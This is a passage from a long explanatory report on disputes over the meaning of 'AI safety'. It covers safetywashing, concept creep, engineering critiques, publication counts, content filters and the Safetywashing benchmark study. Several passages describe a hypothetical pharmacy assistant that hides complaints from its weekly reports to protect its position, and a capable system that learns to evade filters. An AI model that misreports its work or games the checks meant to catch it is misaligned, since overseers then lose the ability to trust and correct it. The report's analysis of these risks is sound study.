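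As evidence, Yitz offered a handful of tweets, picked more or less at random from searches for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". One reader replied that the tweets didn't show that people commonly confuse the two subjects, and that the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics was much older than these filters. The reader also doubted that filters create an illusion of safety, since someone who knows that an image generator can make violent pictures will probably see a filter as a superficial fix. The reader defended the use of filters because users had tricked a chatbot that promoted remote work into making violent threats.

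Later events made the worry about reputation more plausible. Albergotti reported that when Google's Gemini model depicted America's founding fathers as Black, advocates feared that such incidents hurt the whole AI safety movement. In March 2024, a committee that advises the White House held a panel on what AI safety should include. One attendee worried that a broad definition groups content moderation, which is political, with preventing bioweapons, which is not, and that conservatives might then reject both as "woke AI". This is still only a prediction about public opinion.

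Some critics think other people broadened the term on purpose. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti that the confusion was deliberate and benefited people preoccupied with diversity. Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers were trying to destroy efforts to prevent extinction by broadening any word used for those efforts. Neither gave evidence of a plan, and people who feared catastrophe had done some of the broadening themselves. A refusal can annoy a user and damage the term's reputation without anyone planning it.

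The accusation of *safetywashing* is also about motives. Adam Scholl proposed the word in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Safetywashing*, by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. Scholl's example was a new company that was training models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A reader of the post recalled hearing the word often in AI ethics circles in 2018, so people on both sides of the divide have used it. A later benchmark study used the word in its title and applied it to gains in general ability that researchers present as safety progress.

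*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 13 January 2023) lists several ways a company can safety-wash. It can set up a safety team and give it little power, or talk about "safety" when it means that its model is unbiased and not hateful. Vaintrob expected this to confuse the public and draw well-meaning people into harmful companies. Companies also have less reason to do difficult safety work if easier work earns the same praise. The post cites a survey in which claims about animal welfare and "natural" production made over half of consumers more inclined to buy meat, eggs or dairy products. Labels can influence shoppers in this way, though a company choosing a chatbot may check the details more carefully.

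One reader objected that outsiders can measure a factory's carbon emissions, whereas nobody has established the right way to make AI safe. The reader thought that preventing hateful output was relevant to safety, because people who want harmless AI in the future should probably learn to make it harmless now, and warned that "safety-washing" could become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different approach. Vaintrob agreed that this was a danger, but distinguished a researcher who studies sexist output as practice for preventing extinction from a company that works on it because extinction seems too hard. The reader replied that a researcher who sincerely considers the arguments about extinction flimsy, and works on present dangers instead, is also making AI safer and deceives nobody. Both liked the term "existential safety", which would let this researcher keep using the broader word "safety".

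### Isolation and dilution

People who prefer a broad term reply that separate names can keep researchers from learning from one another. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, suggests how that might look. They studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 5 percent of them accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between safety and ethics. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the data, the share of collaborations within one field rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent.

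These two fields already have different names, so the study describes the arrangement Yudkowsky wants. It can't show that the names caused the isolation, since the researchers also differ in training and in which harms they consider urgent. The isolation is also incomplete, as 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, although a single keyword could be enough to qualify. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety research broadened to include subjects such as governance and system safety in response to criticism that it neglected the complex effects of AI on society. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the fields work together on particular problems they share, which they could do while keeping separate names.

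New names may also lose their precision. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, describes this as repeated theft. People who feared extinction called their work "AI safety" until groups with smaller concerns took over the name. They moved to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", hoping that nobody else would want it, but the people it described didn't adopt it. Landau-Taylor is a critic of the movement, and this account is too simple. MIRI and Russell adopted "alignment" to replace "Friendly AI", not "AI safety", and Russell used it broadly from the start. But Landau-Taylor plausibly suggests that other groups took the names because they wanted the prestige. If so, any successful replacement will attract them too.

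"AI security" is becoming ambiguous too. Lin and colleagues reserve it for deliberate attacks, but Gekker and colleagues write that AI security standards should also protect systems from unintentional failures. They also list agreed terminology as one of the field's priorities. Britain added to the confusion in February 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Buyers may soon need to ask the same questions about a product sold as "AI security" as they do about one sold as "AI safety".

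## The claim of safety engineering, and what the counts show

People who hold a third view want "safety" to mean the same thing in AI as it does in safety engineering for aviation or nuclear power, and this would clear up some of the confusion. They think that others, including people who feared extinction, had stretched the term beyond that meaning long before anyone sold a profanity filter as "AI safety".

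### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, borrow the idea of *concept creep* from psychology. Nick Haslam coined the term in 2016 for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and directed at someone weaker. Its meaning then crept vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single unintended act, and horizontally, to new kinds of case, such as adults who shun a colleague at work.

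Fearnley and Habli measure creep in "safety" from the word's engineering sense, which comes from safety science. In that sense, harm to people traditionally means death, injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma. They choose this definition because it is clear enough to compare with other usage, industrial standards put it into practice, and many researchers already describe AI safety as an extension of safety science. They admit that some safety scientists define the word differently.

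Their example of vertical creep is mental wellbeing. Some researchers want safety tests for language models to cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content because these affect users' moods, and the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems that cause psychological harm. Their examples of horizontal creep are systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or damage to democratic institutions, and existential risk. They think the technology itself caused much of this expansion. Engineers could draw clear boundaries around a nuclear plant and list the ways it might fail, but a chatbot can discuss anything with anyone and so causes harms that older machines could not.

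Fearnley and Habli do not analyse security products, so this extension of their argument is the report's own. Calling the pharmacy's wrong dose a safety failure requires no creep, because a child could die of it, but calling the insult one requires vertical creep. The pasted source code is harder to place. Safety engineers count damage to property, but they usually mean equipment and infrastructure, and the programmer who pasted the code destroyed nothing. If the leak counts as harm to property, "safety" has crept horizontally to a new kind of loss.

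Whether existential risk is a new kind of harm is debatable. Fearnley and Habli think it is, because people who worry about it also fear losing human agency and a worthwhile future, which engineers have not traditionally measured. But extinction also kills everyone, and an engineer who treats one death in a crash as a safety matter can hardly exclude eight billion deaths. On that reading, the catastrophic-risk sense of "AI safety" covers the same subject as safety engineering but differs in scale and evidence, since nobody can calculate a failure rate from past extinctions.

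Both extinction and insults look like additions to the meaning of "safety" if the history starts with safety science, but if it starts with Yampolskiy's papers of 2011 and 2012, extinction is the original subject and only insults look like an addition. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they compare two contexts, safety in general and AI safety, as well as two periods. Their evidence is a set of quotations, mostly from 2020 onwards. They make a good case that "safety" means more in AI than in engineering, but they do not establish the order in which "AI safety" acquired its meanings.

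They think creep has mixed effects. One benefit is that a wider meaning encourages people who assess risks to look beyond the model to its users and surroundings, and to ask how different harms might combine. Another is that developers would have to name other harms as well as physical ones in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry developed the method more than sixty years ago, and most safety cases still deal with physical harm.

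Fearnley and Habli list quarrels within the field among the drawbacks of a broad definition of AI safety. Some researchers who work on reliable AI do not want to be associated with the moral movements that promote work on extinction. Fearnley and Habli also warn that mixing safety with other good qualities makes it harder to measure the tradeoffs between them, and makes safetywashing easier. But they think a strictly traditional definition could miss serious harms. They ask researchers, companies and officials to say which meaning they intend, which is sensible but does not settle the dispute.

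### Alignment as a requirement

Heidy Khlaaf objects more strongly in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, dated March 2023, arguing that AI researchers confuse safety with alignment. Khlaaf treats alignment as a *system requirement*, the engineering term for a statement of what a system should do, because it concerns whether the system does what people want. Safety concerns the harm the system may cause to others, even when it does exactly what people want.

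Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. A system requirement might be that the car must move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement might be that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still cause a crash.

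The same could happen at the pharmacy. Suppose the directors want the assistant to answer dosage questions quickly from the official leaflet, and it does so perfectly. A parent asks about a painkiller without mentioning that the child has already had a cold remedy containing the same drug. The assistant gives the correct dose from the leaflet, and the child takes too much of the drug. The assistant did what the directors wanted, so it was aligned with their wishes, but nobody had examined the hazard. Khlaaf would have the pharmacy first define the conditions the assistant is meant to work in, such as who may ask and about which medicines, and then look for ways it could cause harm inside or outside those conditions. A general-purpose chatbot has no such boundaries, so it is nearly impossible to judge its overall safety.

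This objection is strong against companies that treat obedience to their own rules as proof of safety, but weaker against alignment research as a whole. Khlaaf writes that alignment should not count as part of safety, but also that safety engineers must consider harm from failures to meet the intended purpose. The assistant that hides complaints in its weekly report fails in that way, so research on preventing such behaviour seems to count as safety work. Yudkowsky's definition of alignment also requires good results, not just obedience.

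### The charge of "safety revisionism"

The argument became political two years later, when Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accused AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. By this they mean replacing established safety methods with vague ones that keep the old names. They worry mainly about military uses of AI, where officials might approve a dangerous system because its paperwork contains familiar safety terms.

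Khlaaf and Myers West give *safety case* and *red-teaming* as examples of terms that AI developers use differently from the fields they came from. Engineers decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a safety case to argue that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set that limit. In computer security, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect intruders and respond to them, but AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful output. They also compare general tests of AI models to certifying a "generic" vehicle. Aviation authorities approve a particular design under particular requirements, whereas a model's score on a set of puzzles cannot show that it is fit to help select military targets.

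Engineers can put a number on acceptable risk. A Safety Integrity Level, or SIL, limits how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant would draft 200 dangerous doses a year, and no more than one may reach a customer each year. An automatic dose checker could then miss at most one dangerous dose in 200, or 0.5 percent. That falls within SIL 2, which covers failure rates from 0.1 to 1 percent. Microsoft publishes no general accuracy figure for its harm classifiers, so a buyer would have to test one before doing this calculation.

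Somebody also has to choose the limit on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. AI companies instead write their own frameworks, with aims such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe", and don't say how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they stopped.

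Khlaaf and Myers West show that AI developers use several engineering terms in new ways, but offer less evidence for why. They accept that developers may have weakened established principles "purposely or inadvertently", and they group companies that want to sell AI to armies with organisations that warn of extinction. These groups sometimes overlap, but many people who fear extinction want AI development to slow down. Khlaaf and Myers West also suggest that talk of alignment separated "safety" from its practical context, making it easier for the American vice president, J. D. Vance, to dismiss "hand-wringing about safety". That is possible, but politicians who dislike regulation have complained about ordinary safety rules too.

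### The concept and the phrase

Engineers had a concept of safety before anyone worried about superintelligence, but the phrase "AI safety" could still have spread mainly through people who feared catastrophe. Its history in academic writing offers a partial test. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analyses 608 records found by searching Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords.

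| Period | Records |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 |
| 2011 to 2016 | 13 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 60 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 130 |
| 2023 | 86 |
| 2024 | 198 |
| 2025, to 20 June | 120 |

The 1995 record is probably the engineering article "Safe AI—is this possible?", which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cited in their footnote. The next record is from 2011. If safety engineers had used the phrase regularly in the 2000s, some records from that decade should appear here.

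Yampolskiy is the most frequent author, with 25 publications. Yampolskiy's university, Louisville, ties for first among institutions with Oxford, where Nick Bostrom worked for many years. This fits the idea that people concerned with catastrophe brought the phrase into academic use. But the evidence is weak, because 25 publications are only 4 percent of the total, and Oxford's 25 may include work on different subjects. Azmi and colleagues also describe their records as the "most cited", so their search may have found others they left out. Scopus would miss most of the blogs and forums where the early discussion took place.

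By 2025 several groups were using the phrase. The keyword "safety engineering" appears on 8.6 percent of the records, "adversarial machine learning" on 6.6 percent and "AI ethics" on 4.1 percent. The engineers' claim to have had the concept first can therefore be true even if others made the phrase popular, but neither claim gives anyone the right to decide what the phrase should mean now.

### How much research is about AI safety?

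Counting articles by subject gives much larger totals. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publications, trained a model to recognise AI safety research whether or not it contains the phrase. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 English-language articles from 2018 to 2023. The number roughly quadrupled over that period, growing by 312 percent, but AI safety remained about 2 percent of all AI research. An earlier post, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, estimated 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and the same 2 percent share.

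Azmi and colleagues have 266 records for 2018 to 2023, and ETO's total is about 170 times larger. The true ratio is probably smaller because ETO searches a bigger collection, but it seems likely that the great majority of the researchers ETO counts never called their work "AI safety" in a title or abstract.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read a smaller set of papers more closely to find out whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk, as much public discussion suggests. They searched two academic databases for work on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", a search completed on 1 November 2023. They also followed references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of failures. This gave them 2,783 candidates. They removed papers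 that were not mainly about AI, did not express a need for safe algorithms, or applied only to one narrow use, leaving 383.

They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest was "noise and outliers", which covers problems such as a classifier making mistakes because some of its training pictures were mislabeled. The others, from most to least common, were lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, conditions that change over time, and "undesirable behavior". The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the smallest group.

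Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is broad and continues older work on safe technology. They are right that published research addresses many immediate problems. But "robust" is a common word in statistics, so a search for it will find papers on noisy data. They also left out, as they acknowledge, forums such as LessWrong and most papers that had not passed peer review, where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. And a paper doesn't count as safety engineering just because its topic is similar. If it describes a classifier, Khlaaf would still ask where somebody plans to use it and whom its mistakes could hurt.

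*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong, uses a narrower definition centred on the most advanced systems and on misalignment. It covers 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, which a language model classified by title and abstract. The share on AI safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The largest year-on-year jump in the number of safety papers came in 2024, when the count rose from 101 to 370.

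Even under this definition, about a third of the safety papers (783 of 2,328) concern adversarial robustness, red-teaming or safeguards. Tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, and control account for only 98. Adversarial robustness was already the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, overtook it in 2023.

The post also tracks organisations and funders dedicated to AI safety. They were connected to five of the nine safety papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 papers checked for 2026. Their share fell from more than half to about a sixth, while the number of papers connected to them grew thirtyfold. Both people who fear that newcomers have diluted the field and people who welcome them can cite these figures.

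### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller's figures on the separation between safety and ethics also depend on how they selected papers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, released in December 2025, they searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, the safety keywords caught about 91 percent of known safety papers but also 41 percent of papers that did not belong, so they then used a language model to judge whether each paper was about either subject.

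Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Roytburg and Miller then built a network that links any two authors who have written a paper together. In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. A path of five links or fewer connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, that share was 21.5 percent, so the two fields are further apart than chance would explain.

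However, five links connected only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers. Ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be connected this way to each other than to safety researchers, so part of the apparent gap may come from ethics researchers working in many small, scattered groups. The 83.1 percent figure is better evidence of separation.

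### What the definitions put in

Every topic count depends on a definition of AI safety chosen beforehand, so results from a classifier told to include security are not independent evidence that the field includes security. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, treated ethics and policy as branches of AI safety when they counted publications up to 2019, and found strong growth from 2015. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, put ethics in a separate class. They examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety research grew from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics.

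| Research topic | ETO | Juric and colleagues | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious inputs | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety, if the system is highly capable |
| Unfair decisions | Safety | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
| Privacy | Mostly excluded | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
| Robustness of narrow systems | Safety | Safety | Safety, if the keywords match | Reliability |

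These choices are all defensible, but some have odd results. ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. ETO normally excludes research agendas, so a paper like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not count. ETO warns that its definition is broad and its figures are estimates. It has since added separate pages for adversarial machine learning and for AI in cybersecurity, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

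Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "prompt injection", "guardrails" and "input/output filtering". Their ethics keywords include "hate speech" and "content moderation". A paper about a guardrail that blocks hate speech could therefore count as a bridge between two fields, although its authors might think they had worked on a single product. Roytburg and Miller also told the language model to count research on making chatbots produce less harmful content as AI safety, and to exclude protection against traditional cyberattacks. Their results are therefore not independent evidence that filters belong to AI safety or that ordinary security doesn't, because they made those decisions in advance.

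Silva and Oduro call the definitions their "main design decision". Their study argues in part that AI safety neglects racism, and it reports that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race. But each paper could belong to only one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so many papers on racial bias would automatically have been classed as ethics. The figure is still informative about the papers left in the safety class. A study of jailbreaks, for example, could have tested whether safeguards work equally well for speakers of different dialects.

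The counts therefore give each of the three views limited support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can cite the variety of research that scholars call AI safety. People who prefer separate names can cite the mostly separate groups of co-authors and the small number of papers on deception and control. Engineers can cite the work on reliability that preceded the phrase or never used it. A count can show that a label covers many topics, but it can't show whether researchers would do better work under one label or several.

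The trends are more informative than the totals. Counts based on narrow definitions, broad definitions and the phrase itself all show rapid growth, and the conference post and Scopus both show a sharp rise in 2024. The choice of definition alone is unlikely to explain that agreement.

### The phrase outside research

Word counts from outside academic research are less useful for telling the different senses apart. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025, but combined "safe", "safety" and "safely" into one total.

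| Word group | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

In 2022 OpenAI used "safety" and "alignment" about equally often, but in 2024 it used "safety" and its variants 17 times as often as "alignment". The change coincides with OpenAI's growth from a research laboratory into a company with a mass-market product. OpenAI also changed the label on a 2023 article about AGI from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". The word counts are not adjusted for the number or length of articles each year, and they combine every meaning of "safety". One 2024 article, for example, is about child safety, which may be unrelated to superintelligence or prompt injection.

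Company reports and news coverage show that concern about AI increased, but not whether people called it "AI safety". *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) records that the share of companies' annual reports mentioning a risk from AI rose from 9.8 to 30.4 percent in 2024, then to 41.2 percent in 2025. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of news articles containing language about danger, such as warnings and risky situations, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after ChatGPT's release. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining which ones they meant.

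None of these studies tracks how sellers of filters and security tools use "AI safety", or which sense employers intend in job advertisements. Nor do they examine web searches, which could show when the public took up the phrase but not what people hoped to find. Microsoft and Cisco do use the phrase for content filters and protection against attacks, but these examples don't show how common that use is among sellers.

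A better study could start with a fixed list of perhaps fifty companies that sell such tools and collect archived copies of their product pages for every three months since January 2022. Researchers would count uses of "AI safety", "AI security", "guardrails" and "trust and safety" per 10,000 words, so that added text on a website would not by itself raise the figures. Two people who could not see the date or the company's name would then sort each use by the harm described in the surrounding text, with a separate category for uses where no harm is described. The same method would work for news articles and job advertisements.

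If the share of uses about catastrophe fell while their number held steady, new meanings would have been added without replacing the old one. If both fell, the complaint that newcomers took the phrase away would be more convincing. Many uses with no stated harm would support Khlaaf's worry that the word reassures buyers without informing them. The researchers would also need a rule for counting product names. "Azure AI Content Safety" contains "AI" and "safety" but not the exact phrase, and Microsoft repeats the name on so many pages that counting it or not could change the result for the whole industry.

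## Whether product safeguards help with advanced AI

If the filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers could also stop it from helping someone build a weapon, that would be a better reason to call both uses "AI safety" than any count of papers. But if the filter does nothing about a model that hides its own failures, the shared name covers problems that need separate solutions.

### One filter for insults and weapons

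A developer could train the kind of classifier used in the pharmacy's harm filter on dangerous questions about pathogens instead of slurs, and run it at the same points before and after the model. Cisco's list puts profanity and nuclear weapons in one group, which is reasonable for a list of what a text classifier can look for, though it would be a strange way to rank dangers.

AI companies include safeguards of this kind in their plans for preventing catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI first rated a model "Critical" in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026. It concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access,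 could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four kinds of protection: aligning the model, running it in a *sandbox* (a sealed-off computing environment), blocking harmful use, and monitoring. A filter like the pharmacy's is a way of blocking harmful use. OpenAI wants to protect released models "against misuse and misalignment at scale", so it expects the layers together to handle both criminals and faults in the model.

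Filtering is much harder when the stakes are higher. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of forbidden material and each attempt is independent. If the pharmacy's assistant produces 1,000 insults a month, about ten reach a customer, and the pharmacy can apologise. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one success, and over 100 attempts the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to just under 10 percent. These figures are invented, and real attempts are not independent, but they show why a filter that is good enough for insults must be combined with monitoring to be much use against weapons.

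### What a request doesn't reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers expect too much of models. They focus mainly on misuse, and their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

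Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain it wasn't helping one. A model that wrote only true sentences could still help with disinformation, because someone could add misleading context to its accurate summaries. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones. The pharmacy's assistant has the same problem with questions about toxic gas, because it should tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous together but can't see who is typing.

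Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also think misuse is easier to identify afterwards than to prevent request by request, since an analyst can look at hundreds of messages from one account and sometimes at the attack itself. In their view, testers should stop asking whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes, and should look for new abilities early enough for others to prepare. They would give this work to outsiders, because a developer that discovers its model is useful for hacking, and can't prevent it, would have to admit that it released the model knowingly.

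Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They also gave intimate images made without consent as an example, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person shown has consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a developer to have its model refuse all nude images, though they would not accept a blanket refusal to write emails.

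That correction weakens the claim in the essay's title. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile, the model's lack of context doesn't settle whether it should refuse, and a developer has to weigh the harm prevented against the harmless uses lost. Blocking some legitimate questions about dangerous viruses might be justified if it makes a pandemic less likely. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply by Cullen, accepts many of the essay's points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

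Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing when people mostly worried that a chatbot would supply dangerous information. They answered that this information was already on the internet and that a bioterrorist's real difficulties were in the laboratory. That answer is less reassuring about a model like Astra, which can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself. Their advice is still more useful than their examples, since they specifically wanted testers to give early warning of systems that could automate a long chain of hacking steps.

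Andrew Ng, who teaches AI and founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, would drop the term "AI safety". In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, Ng (2025) compares AI to a laptop, which people can use well or badly, and notes that nobody campaigns for "laptop safety". He argues that only an application of AI can be safe or unsafe, and that "responsible AI" is a better name because it reminds people that they choose the applications. Ng also thinks that the 2023 summit on AI safety slowed European development without making anyone safer, but he gives no measurements to support this.

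Ng accepts that some products are unsafe because of how they were built, such as an airplane that is likely to crash even with an attentive and skilled pilot. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model is more like a laptop or an airplane, and the pharmacy has examples of both. The programmer who pasted in source code used a working tool carelessly. The managers who received dishonest weekly reports had used the assistant for its intended purpose, and the fault was in what it had learned during training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect their argument to apply less strongly to accidents and reward hacking, and they think it makes sense to study the model itself when people rely too heavily on its medical advice, as the parent did.

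*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), by safety engineers at the University of York, divides safety work into two stages. Downstream work is the traditional assessment of a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream work examines a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, and covers both instructions for making bombs and the model's ability to evade human control. Researchers study these two risks at the same stage, but the same remedy may not work for both.

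### A filter and a model's aims

A filter checks requests and answers but does not change the model. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has learned to protect its position and leaves a complaint out of its weekly report. A harm filter would find nothing to block, even with a stricter threshold, because the rest of the report is polite sentences about parcels and refunds.

People who worry about loss of control raise a more general version of this objection. A filter needs a description of forbidden material, but a capable system could pursue an unwanted aim through many steps that each look harmless. It might also learn what the filter detects. A developer who judged the model by how rarely the filter blocked it could then think the model had become more honest when it had only become better at avoiding the filter.

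Refusal training is different because it changes the model. Meta trained Llama 2 using human comparisons of answers, and such comparisons might teach a model to report honestly as well as to refuse requests about crimes. But people can only reward the behaviour they notice. If the pharmacy's managers like short, cheerful reports and never check them, training on their preferences could make the sixth failure worse. Finding out whether training has improved a model's aims or only its outward behaviour depends partly on measurement.

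### What safety benchmarks measure

Developers usually support claims about safety with *benchmarks*, standard sets of scored questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), a study with the same title as Scholl's post, Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated whether these scores measure anything apart from general ability. They suspected that a company could train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise and present the result as safety progress, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone.

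Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They calculated a capability score for each model. If every model is a point in a space with one axis per test, the *first principal component* is the direction in which the points are most spread out. A model's score is its position along that direction, *C*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂, where *z* is a rescaled test result and *w* is the weight that the component gives to the test. This one number captured 70.8 percent of the variation between the chat models.
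3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100 percent if the two orders are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

For *n* models with no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The following example is invented and uses five chatbots and only two ability tests. With two positively correlated tests, the first principal component weights them equally, so the capability score is their sum divided by √2.

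| Chatbot | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.41 | −1.41 | −2.0 | 30% | 70% |
| B | −0.71 | 0 | −0.5 | 45% | 60% |
| C | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 41% | 80% |
| D | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 60% | 50% |
| E | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 72% | 65% |

The chatbots rank in the same order on truthfulness as on capability, except that B and C trade places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. For jailbreaks, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is −30 percent. A company that replaced chatbot C with chatbot E could advertise a 31-point gain in truthfulness, even though the new chatbot was only better at tests in general and resisted fewer jailbreaks.

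Ren and colleagues also compared the safety scores with the amount of computing used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The researchers called any correlation below 40 percent low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing |
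|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that matches human preferences | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment across age, gender and race | 33.2% | 34.2% |
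| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text-based adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot that should treat sweet wrappers differently from lost phones. MT-Bench is a common test of "alignment".

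The jailbreak and discrimination tests measured something that did not improve automatically with larger models, whereas scores on the alignment test, MT-Bench, looked much like those on another ability test. These results do not fit the view that alignment is serious safety work and product safeguards are a distraction. But MT-Bench scores replies by whether people would prefer them, so the pharmacy's assistant could do very well on it and still leave complaints out of its report. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks do not capture the cases that worry alignment researchers most.

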